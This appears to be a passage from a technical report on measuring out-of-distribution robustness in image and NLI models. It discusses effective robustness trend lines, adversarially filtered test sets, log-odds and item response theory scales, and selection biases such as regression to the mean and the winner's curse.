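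### Measuring robustness from a trend line

Suppose one model scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a shifted test, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, while the first model's drops by only 5. To decide which is more robust, we need to know how ordinary models with the same ImageNet scores would do on the shifted test.

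Taori and colleagues took 78 models whose training had no special robustness measures, plotted each model's standard accuracy against its OOD accuracy, and fitted a line. They write the line as β(x), the expected OOD accuracy of a model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above the line:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(standard accuracy of f).

If β gave 68% for a standard score of 80% and 80% for a standard score of 90%, the two models in the example would have effective robustness of +7 and −4 points. The researchers fitted the line to log-odds instead of raw percentages because the points then lie close to a straight line.

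On ordinary shifts, models' ImageNet accuracy closely predicted their accuracy on the shifted test set. It explained essentially all the variation in scores on ImageNetV2, a newly collected imitation of ImageNet's test set (r² = 1.00). On ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, r² was 0.95. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) partly explains why accuracy drops under such shifts. The OOD sets it examined had a larger share of images that were hard for the model to classify, and this difference was a major source of the drop.

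Hardly anything moved models off the line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy. Training on a half, a quarter or a thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy on both test sets, but the models stayed on the line. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and the effect was inconsistent. A network trained on 11,000 image classes was 2.1 points above the line, while one trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it.

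Robustness to artificially difficult pictures was also a weak predictor of robustness to ordinary shifts. Among models outside the standard group, effective robustness to blur, noise and similar corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For small adversarial changes to the pixels, the correlation was −0.05. Image researchers had thus already found many models that had a real advantage on tests built to be hard but almost no advantage on an ordinary shift.

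### The bend in ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A keeps only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines relating models' accuracy on ImageNet-A to their accuracy on ImageNet, one on each side of ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A.

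A slope that steep can produce gains that appear only on hard tests, without any extra robustness. If a change in training data raises a model's ImageNet accuracy by a quarter of a point on the steep part of the curve, its ImageNet-A accuracy should rise by about two points. Most researchers would dismiss the quarter point as noise, so they would report a gain on the hard test and none on the ordinary one, even though the model would be exactly on trend.

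Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtering can make a test that is hard only for a particular class of existing models. They cite Swag, a filtered test of common sense, as another example. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT scored 86%.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who built ImageNet-A, view it more favourably. Networks that were not used in the filtering also misclassified its pictures. The researchers take this as evidence that many networks share weaknesses, such as relying on colour, texture or background. For example, a hummingbird feeder could lead a classifier to predict a hummingbird. In their experiments, ten times as much training data raised accuracy by less than 10%, and better architectures were more promising.

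The two readings are compatible, because many networks about as accurate as ResNet-50 can misclassify a picture that a slightly better network classifies easily. DenseNet-121, which scored about 2%, is a little less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so it belongs on the flat part of the curve. Its low score shows that the networks share weaknesses, but not that those weaknesses are hard to fix.

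### A trend from three baselines

The fine-tuning study allows a rough version of the same analysis. Stacey and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 and 20,000 SNLI examples, in addition to the usual baseline of 10,000. All scores below are averages over five runs.

| Training examples | SNLI | Standard-OOD | Challenge-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.18 | 80.95 | 59.71 |
| 10,000 | 92.47 | 79.63 | 59.62 |
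| 20,000 | 92.78 | 79.18 | 59.57 |
| 10,000, with 15% chosen by uncertainty | 92.80 | 80.28 | 61.07 |

Here the trend slopes downward. Quadrupling the ordinary training data raised the SNLI score by 0.60 points and lowered Standard-OOD by 1.77, while Challenge-OOD barely moved. Uncertainty sampling reached the same SNLI accuracy as the 20,000-example baseline but scored 1.10 points higher on Standard-OOD and 1.50 higher on Challenge-OOD. (A straight line through the three baselines, in raw percentages, puts the Standard-OOD advantage at 1.3 points.)

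Stacey and colleagues describe the method's Standard-OOD performance as similar to the baseline's, but measured against the trend, the method seems to have avoided a loss. The gap between the two groups of tests is also narrower by this measure than in the plain comparison with the 10,000-example baseline, where the gains are 0.65 and 1.45 points.

Three data points are very weak evidence of a trend, though. They span 0.6 percentage points on SNLI, or about 60 test questions. More than three quarters of the fall in Standard-OOD comes from SciTail, where the score dropped from 76.54% to 69.65%, and SciTail scores vary a lot between runs. The model with randomly replaced examples should lie on the line, but it is half a percentage point below. Extending the line to GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning, which scored 85.02% on SNLI, gives an impossible Standard-OOD accuracy of 102%.

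Uncertainty sampling does less well when averaged over 20 runs. It scores about 0.35 points above the same line on Standard-OOD and 0.9 points above it on Challenge-OOD, which restores most of the contrast between standard and hard tests. The direct comparison with the 20,000-example baseline is slightly more reliable than the comparison with the line, because uncertainty sampling scored higher on all five standard sets and SciTail accounts for only a third of the lead. But that comparison is also based on five runs.

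The choice of reference models matters even more than the noise. DeBERTa-base, trained on all of SNLI, scored 92.64% on SNLI and 76.32% on Standard-OOD, while DeBERTa-large scored 93.13% and 79.52%. On the steep trend line through these two models, the 0.33 points that uncertainty sampling added on SNLI should have come with about two points on Standard-OOD, so the actual gain of 0.65 points would count as a shortfall.

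The falling trend is the better reference for this question because it comes from the same model trained on more of the same data. It approximates what would have happened if GPT-4o-mini had reached 92.8% on SNLI without any special selection. A proper test would need many more training sizes, with about 20 runs at each.

### How the choice of filtering model affects a test

A test filtered with one network can't show how the results would have differed with another. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models as the filter. They applied AFLite, the algorithm that removes predictable examples, to the validation questions of SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They then tested all 18 models on the questions that remained after each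 filtering.

They used separate models for filtering and evaluation, even when both came from the same pretrained model. For NLI, they fine-tuned one copy on a tenth of the training data to produce the features for AFLite, and fine-tuned another on the full data for evaluation. They ran both steps three times and averaged the results.

Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly all models. Most scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI questions. After the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, filtered the questions, none scored above 45%, where chance is 33%. So filtering finds questions that are hard for models in general, as well as some that are hard mainly for the filtering model.

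Weaknesses specific to each model still had a substantial effect. A model usually fell several places in the ranking when it was evaluated on a test set filtered using its own pretrained version, and no model rose. The evaluated model and the filtering model were fine-tuned separately, so the extra penalty probably comes from weaknesses that both acquired in pretraining.

The rest of the ranking was unstable too. On the most heavily filtered NLI sets, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, and a few different answers could reorder them. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to score higher, though their exact order depended on the filter.

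The harder test questions often had doubtful labels, as in the searches for hard training data. Five people had labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI validation question, and they agreed less often on the questions that remained after strong filtering. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If a model gains two points on such a set, part of the gain may come from better guessing which label most people chose when they disagreed.

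Tests that people wrote to fool a particular model showed similar signs of an extra penalty for that model. After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, about half of the models scored at chance on the first round of ANLI, and only the largest DeBERTa models clearly beat chance on the later two. RoBERTa-large, which the writers were trying to fool in those two rounds, again scored below chance. On AdversarialQA, which combines the three sets from *Beat the AI*, all models scored lower as the targeted model got stronger. Only two of the models in the comparison had served as targets, so the evidence for an extra penalty is weaker here than for filtering.

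The largest of these models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but ANLI has remained difficult for later models, more so than Swag did. In experiments by Stacey and colleagues, before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored 77.0%, 63.9% and 58.3% on ANLI's three rounds, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 79.7%, 71.5% and 67.1%. Neither model was used to collect ANLI, yet both found the later rounds harder. The people who wrote the examples evidently found weaknesses that aren't specific to RoBERTa, unless the later rounds simply have more disputed labels.

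Filtering can also make before-and-after comparisons misleading. If a test contains only questions that a particular trained model gets wrong, that model scores zero on it. Any change in training, even a new random seed, can then only raise the score, and the gain may not appear on other tests. A fair control is a freshly trained model that was not used in the filtering. The fine-tuning study mostly avoids this problem, because ANLI's writers targeted other models and the study's retrained control, with random replacements, did no better than the baseline on Challenge-OOD.

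### Subgroups that the line hides

On many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern that Taori and colleagues found and researchers call accuracy on the line. This seems to suggest that shortcuts do little harm, because if models reached high in-distribution scores by learning cues that fail elsewhere, the highest-scoring models should do worse on OOD data.

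Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that the line can be an average over groups that behave in opposite ways. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each of several tasks. Their method, OODSelect, searches the OOD test set for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy. The table lists the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on these subsets.

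| Task | OOD examples | Subset with a falling trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Pictures in different styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

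Across models, the correlation with in-distribution accuracy was 0.86 for accuracy on the full set of X-rays and −0.60 for accuracy on the 55,000 selected ones. Both can be true because gains on the remaining X-rays can outweigh losses on the selected ones. Suppose, for example, that one more point of in-distribution accuracy lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on the selected 77% of X-rays and raises it by 3 points on the other 23%. Overall accuracy then rises by about 0.5 points, which hides the loss on the selected X-rays.

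Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation close to zero on the examples that models most often misclassified, unlike on the selected examples. This may be partly because nearly all the models fail on these examples, so their scores vary little. Picking the examples furthest from the training data didn't reveal the falling trend either. Sorting a test set by difficulty or distance is therefore a poor way to find the cases where a model's shortcuts reduce its accuracy, and a gain on a test selected only for low scores is weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on a shortcut.

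A search through thousands of examples will turn up some negative correlations by luck, so the team ran the search with one group of models and measured the correlation on others. When the two groups had entirely different architectures, the correlations changed in strength but the conclusion held. A harder objection to answer is that a difference in labelling conventions would look the same as a shortcut. If the OOD labels follow a stricter rule than the training labels, a model that learns the training rule more faithfully will do worse on examples where the two rules differ. The SciTail scores in the fine-tuning study may have fallen for this reason.

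When Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 SNLI pairs, its SNLI score rose from 82.39% to 92.61% and its Standard-OOD average rose from 79.15% to 81.38%, but its Challenge-OOD average fell from 76.85% to 65.90%. The largest drop, from 85.10% to 58.82%, was on the implied entailments of INLI-I. The same training lowered both the Standard-OOD and Challenge-OOD averages for GPT-4o-mini. No single line relates SNLI accuracy to OOD accuracy across these models and tests, so an effective robustness score in NLI means little unless it is reported with the reference models and test sets used to compute it.

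Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line. If they are right, those datasets can't test for shortcuts, and harder training data may have reduced a model's reliance on them even when its score on a standard shift stays flat. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, raise a similar doubt about question answering by comparing OOD scores with failures already documented in the same kind of model.

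It is also unclear which data are unfamiliar to large pretrained models. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that training sets drawn from the whole web may already cover the test domains. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their language models may have seen some of the OOD datasets. In the OODSelect experiments, models pretrained on images and text, with no further training on the tasks, showed strong positive correlations (0.62 to 1.00) on the same subsets where the other models had shown negative ones. These pretrained models may still rely on shortcuts. They had no training on either side of the shift, or had possibly seen both sides already, so for them there may have been no shift to measure.

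### Rival criteria for a genuine gain

The simplest criterion is higher average accuracy on OOD data. It has a strong practical case, because someone who uses a model on unfamiliar text cares how often it is right, not how its accuracy compares with a fitted line. But the average depends on which tests are included. In the fine-tuning study, for example, COPA-NLI accounts for a large share of the gain.

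Accuracy above the trend addresses a different problem, which is that a generally better model can be mistaken for a more robust one. By this criterion, the model with 80% and 75% in the opening example could beat the one with 90% and 76%, although its OOD accuracy is lower. In practice, the difference in OOD accuracy can be much larger. Taori and colleagues took models trained to resist adversarial changes and tested them on video frames, where a classifier has to stay correct across nearly identical pictures. These models were 6.7 points above the trend on average, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted test than an ordinary ResNet-50. Their effective robustness came mainly from low accuracy on the standard test.

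For this reason, Taori and colleagues also require what they call relative robustness:

τ = OOD accuracy with the change − OOD accuracy without it.

A useful change should make both ρ and τ positive. That also seems a sensible minimum for harder training data, but both can be positive even when the gain comes from only one kind of test.

Worst-group accuracy is used because a high average doesn't help the people on whose cases a model keeps failing. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares two fake-news detectors whose average accuracies on Chinese social media posts were almost identical, at 91.58% and 91.63%, but which scored 86.96% and 89.66% on their weakest topics. However, worst-group accuracy depends on how the groups are defined, and it is noisy when they are small. If each test set in the fine-tuning study counts as a group, the weakest is the third round of ANLI, where uncertainty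 sampling lost 0.26 points over five runs and gained 0.49 over 20.

The last criterion is transfer to tests that are hard for other reasons, or that were filtered using another model. It is the most direct check on whether harder training data do more than match a particular kind of hard test. The two kinds of test can give different results. In the randomised trial, RoBERTa's gains carried over to questions written to fool other models, but not to SearchQA, which was about as hard for other reasons.

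Requiring gains to transfer to other tests can also be too strict. A model that stops relying on word overlap should improve only where word overlap misleads, so a lack of change on SearchQA-style tests doesn't make the improvement fake. It is reasonable to expect the gain to extend to new tests of the same weakness, including ones built from other sources and against other models. Worst-group accuracy would reflect the gain if the weak group were among the groups measured, while average accuracy might barely change.

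Transfer deserves the most weight in judging harder training data, because a narrow match between training and test data can satisfy any of the other three. An experiment could filter one pool of questions separately with several unrelated models. It would then compare a model trained on hard examples with a control that has the same in-distribution accuracy, on every filtered set and on the unfiltered pool. If the model trained on hard examples led only on sets filtered by models closely related to the one that chose its training examples, shared blind spots would be the likely explanation. A similar lead on all the filtered sets would rule that out, but distinguishing a broader gain from difficulty matching would require tests from other sources that are hard for other reasons.

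## How the scale of measurement changes the apparent gain

A model that gains one percentage point of accuracy removes one in 40 of its errors if it starts at 60%, but one in seven if it starts at 93%. Most studies of hard training data report gains in percentage points, so part of the contrast between hard and ordinary test sets could come from the scale alone.

### Equal improvements, unequal gains

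The one-parameter model that Kordi and colleagues used to grade questions shows how large this effect should be. In it, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))). Solving for θ − β gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − β.

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. A rise in ability therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds on every question, however hard it is. The effect on accuracy depends on the slope of the curve:

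dp/dθ = e^(−(θ − β)) / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))² = p(1 − p).

A small rise of Δ in ability adds about p(1 − p)Δ to accuracy. A rise of 0.1 adds about 2.4 percentage points at 60% accuracy, 1.6 at 80% and 0.65 at 93%. The gain is largest at 50% and shrinks equally in either direction, so a test at 20% gains as much as one at 80%.

The noise also depends on p(1 − p), which is the variance of the score on a single question for a model with accuracy p. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on many benchmarks the difference between two models' scores on the same question has about the same variance. The accuracy gain from a given improvement grows with p(1 − p), but the standard error grows only with its square root. Detecting that improvement therefore takes about 3.7 times as many questions at 93% accuracy as at 60%. If test sets are the same size, a model that has improved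 equally on all of them is more likely to show a significant gain on the harder ones.

These figures apply only if all the questions in a test are about equally hard. If they aren't, the gain is Δ times the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, which is always smaller than the gain calculated from the overall score. In the extreme case, a model that is certain to get half the questions right and the other half wrong scores 50% but gains nothing from a small rise in ability.

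On a real test, a model can get most questions either always right or always wrong. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ten attempts at each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. It got 906 wrong every time and 524 right every time. Its accuracy was 37%, so the simple formula predicts a gain of 2.3 points from a rise of 0.1 in log-odds. But the other 570 questions could add at most about 0.7 points. (The true figure is a little higher, because a model that fails ten times might still succeed on a later attempt.) The same improvement can therefore raise accuracy by quite different amounts on two tests where the model starts with the same score.

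### The fine-tuning study in log-odds

Stacey and colleagues report only percentages, so the log-odds below were calculated for this report from their published scores. This can be done either by converting each group's average accuracy or by converting the accuracy on each test set and then averaging the changes.

| Gain from uncertainty sampling | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI-trained, 20 runs: points | 0.94 | 0.11 |
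| Log-odds of the group average | 0.039 | 0.007 |
| Average log-odds gain per set | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| MultiNLI-trained, 5 runs: points | 1.42 | 0.01 |
| Log-odds of the group average | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Average log-odds gain per set | 0.060 | −0.007 |

The groups still differ after the change of scale. If the standard sets had gained the same 0.039 as the challenging ones, their average accuracy would have risen by about 0.63 points. It rose by 0.11, so the scale accounts for roughly 0.3 points of the 0.83-point gap between the two groups' accuracy gains.

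In the SNLI experiment, converting each set separately reduces the contrast between challenging and standard sets from more than eight to one in points to about two and a half to one. The contrast shrinks because the MultiNLI gains came at high accuracy, where each point adds more on the converted scale. On the matched half of MultiNLI, a standard test, the converted gain was 0.059, larger than on any challenging set except COPA-NLI, which gained 0.183.

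The statistical evidence for the contrast is also weaker in log-odds. A significant gain on one group and a non-significant gain on the other don't show that the two gains differ, so the difference needs its own test. If scores on the test sets vary independently between runs, the gap of 0.83 points is about twice its standard error, which is borderline significant. The gap in average log-odds per set is only about 1.3 times its standard error. In the MultiNLI experiment, however, the contrast is as strong in log-odds as in points.

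On MultiNLI's own questions, measuring in log-odds reverses the order of the gains from training on uncertain examples. The questions that Cosma and colleagues sorted as hard gained most in points but least in log-odds, at 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the ambiguous questions and 0.16 for the easy ones. The log-odds gains on SNLI's own test questions follow the same order, at 0.01 for hard, 0.04 for ambiguous and 0.15 for easy.

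A change of scale can't explain the randomised trial's results, because it can shrink or stretch a gain on a single test but never turn it into a loss. In log-odds, RoBERTa's score rose by 0.55 on D_BERT and fell by 0.61 on SearchQA, so the training questions didn't make the model uniformly better.

### Where log-odds mislead

Log-odds are a fair scale only if a given rise in ability changes them equally on every question. The two-parameter version of the model drops this assumption by giving each question a discrimination, a, which multiplies θ − β. The gain from a small rise in ability, Δ, is then a·p(1 − p)Δ. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted both versions to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a right answer. It rejected equal discrimination on all eight, and the fitted values of a varied about tenfold within each benchmark.

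By comparison, p(1 − p) varies less than fourfold between 60% and 93% accuracy. A test set with unusually discriminating questions could therefore show a larger log-odds gain even if the model had improved equally everywhere. Nobody seems to have measured whether the challenging NLI sets discriminate more than the ordinary ones.

Even the two-parameter model assumes that a more able language model has a better chance on every question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by placing language models and questions in a shared space and letting the distance between them affect the log-odds. Training could then bring a language model closer to one kind of hard question and further from another, which is much more like what happened in the trial.

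Guessing causes a different problem. The three-parameter model, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted to two multilingual benchmarks, adds a floor, c, for the success rate of a very weak model:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β))).

With a = 1, the gain from a small rise in ability becomes Δ(p − c)(1 − p)/(1 − c). The floor is about a third for a test with three equally common labels and a half for one with two. These are the gains in points for a rise of 0.1:

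| Accuracy before | No guessing | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 93% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The basic formula overstates how much the scale favours the hard NLI sets because it ignores the accuracy a model can get by guessing. With guessing included, the expected advantage of a 60% test over an 80% one almost disappears for three-way NLI, and with two labels the 80% test has the advantage. With a guessing floor of one third, the log-odds gains on MultiNLI's hard, ambiguous and easy questions become 0.11, 0.11 and 0.16. The easy questions still gain most, but by a smaller margin.

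The correction makes the COPA-NLI result look even stranger. Baseline accuracy is 56.45%, barely above the 50% floor, where a rise in ability should hardly affect accuracy, yet accuracy rose by 4.44 points. Corrected for the floor, that is a log-odds gain of 0.63, about ten times the gain on MultiNLI. A general improvement of that size would have been obvious on every other test. Training on unusual examples more likely changed how the model handled this one format.

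The floor is also less fixed than the formula assumes. RoBERTa-large scored below a third, the chance rate, on two rounds of ANLI because the writers had designed examples to fool models like it, and the formula can't produce a score that low. On the safety benchmarks, adding a guessing term improved the fit in only one of eight cases, though guessing has no fixed chance of producing a safe response there.

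If 4% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores about 96%. This ceiling matters most on ordinary test sets, where scores are already close to it. Stacey and colleagues judged 4% of ordinary SNLI training pairs to be mislabelled. If the matched MultiNLI test has the same error rate, a baseline of 86.90% leaves about nine points to gain instead of 13, and the log-odds gain from uncertainty sampling rises from 0.059 to 0.083.

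Hard sets probably have more disputed labels, so their ceilings may be lower. The ceiling on ANLI's first round can't be much below 80%, because Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 79.7% there before fine-tuning. A ceiling of 85% would raise the gain on that round from 0.036 to 0.055. Correcting for disputed labels could therefore widen or narrow the contrast between the groups, and only careful relabelling of the test sets would show which.

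### Sorting by a noisy score

Grouping test data by how badly a model does on them can lead to regression to the mean. A low score reflects real difficulty and some bad luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement. The low-scoring group therefore tends to score higher when measured again, even if nothing has changed.

ImageNetV2's creators tried to match their new pictures to ImageNet's by selection frequency, the share of annotators who accept a picture's label. But they had only about ten judgments per picture, and the new pictures came from a pool of generally lower quality, so a high measured frequency probably overstated a new picture's true one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. Those coins have the same record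 as a two-headed coin, but they will land heads only about half the time when flipped again.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new annotators. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet's pictures and 80.7% for the pictures meant to match them. After correcting for this difference, only 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Much of the apparent failure to generalize came from a difference in difficulty that the matching had not removed.

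The effect is also strong when researchers sort individual questions by one model's answers. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, whose accuracy was only 1.6 points higher overall. Among 454 questions that Llama 3 got right at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Among 187 that it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Looking only at those groups would suggest that the update helped on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

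This asymmetry arises partly because Cacioli excluded questions that both versions always got wrong, so a question that the old model never solved stayed in only if the new one solved it at least once. Most of the changes were too large to be noise from ten attempts. They probably reflect real quirks of each version, but the lesson for sorting is the same, because a new model won't share all the quirks that put a question in the old model's "hard" group.

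In the fine-tuning study, this problem is probably small. Stacey and colleagues sorted whole test sets by their average score over five runs, and scores on the challenging sets were all at least four points below the 70% line. Only SciTail's placement is doubtful. Its baseline score was 72.55%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, but it would have counted as challenging under the 20,000-example baseline, which scored 69.65%.

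The 20-run results help check whether bad luck put some sets in the challenging group. If it had, the baseline's average there should have risen with more runs, and its average on the standard sets should have fallen. Instead, the challenging average went from 59.62% to 59.57% and the standard average from 79.63% to 79.80%. Bad luck is even less likely to have affected the grouping of the MultiNLI questions, since Cosma and colleagues sorted them by the training behaviour of other models.

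### Picking the winner

The average for uncertainty sampling on the challenging sets fell from 61.07% to 60.51%, while the baseline stayed the same. This fits a different bias, the winner's curse, in which researchers who pick the highest-scoring of several methods tend to pick one whose score reflects luck as well as quality.

Stacey and colleagues compared four ways of choosing hard examples. If all four were equally good, the best measured score would on average be about one standard error too high. For uncertainty sampling, the spread across five runs gives a standard error of roughly 0.56 points, and the fall was also 0.56 points. The match is partly a coincidence, because the methods probably aren't equally good and a fall of one standard error is common anyway. Still, selecting the best of the four methods explains the result better than the sorting of the test sets does. COPA-NLI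 accounts for more than four fifths of the fall.

Giving the winner more runs was the right remedy, but it fully works only if the new runs replace the old ones. If the 20 runs include the original five, the other 15 gained about 0.77 points on the challenging sets and lost about 0.07 on the standard ones, so the contrast would remain but the gain on the challenging sets would be smaller.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the same bias on public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of a benchmark's tasks and recorded how far the top model's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled this excess down to the full number of tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, it was 0.9 points. Seven of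 the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than this.

Xu and colleagues checked the correction by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. Both errors are much larger than the gains in the fine-tuning study, although a leaderboard compares many more candidates than that study did.

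Reporting the best of several runs has a similar effect, and it favours methods whose results vary more. The best of three runs scores, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If training on selected data is less stable, as it was on COPA-NLI, the model trained on that data gains more than the baseline. This may have added to the small NLI gains in *Dataset Cartography*, which also come from the best of three runs.

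### What recent work recommends

The simplest remedy for the winner's curse is to choose a method on one set of questions and measure it on another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, freeze a shortlist of candidates, then split a fresh pool of questions many times, using one part of each split to choose a candidate and the other to score it. The result estimates how well those candidates, with that selection rule, would do on new questions, but not how well a new search for candidates would do. For training data, the same separation would mean choosing a data-selection method on one group of OOD sets and reporting its gain on others.

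More training runs can't make up for having too few test questions. Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating runs on the same test reduces only prediction noise. ANLI's three rounds have 3,200 questions in total, so by Wang's rule of thumb, a comparison of two models at about 60% accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points with one answer per question. Repeated runs would lower that error, but not to zero.

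Wang recommends comparing models question by question and averaging several answers to each. When only overall scores are compared on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With both methods, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

Researchers can also report ability instead of accuracy, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does with the two-parameter model. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two models that both answered 83.3% of questions correctly but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first did better on the harder and more discriminating questions. But such estimates need results from many models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that evaluations often include few models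 relative to the number of questions, which makes difficulty estimates imprecise. A study that fine-tunes one model would have to get its difficulty estimates from another source.

A mixed model is a more practical choice for a before-and-after comparison. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends this kind of regression, which estimates AI models' abilities and questions' difficulties together. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, also recommends that evaluators say whether they are measuring accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on the wider population those questions represent. Two AI models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

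Applied to hard training data, the regression could take the form

log-odds of a right answer = A + B·S + C·S·H − β + r,

where S is 1 for a model trained on selected examples and 0 for the baseline, H is 1 for a challenging test set and 0 for a standard one, β is the question's difficulty, and r is the luck of a particular training run. B is the gain on standard sets, and C is the extra gain on challenging ones. An equal improvement everywhere would make C zero, whatever the gains look like in percentage points. With only 11 test sets, the model would also need to let the gain vary from set to set, or COPA-NLI alone could make C look significant.
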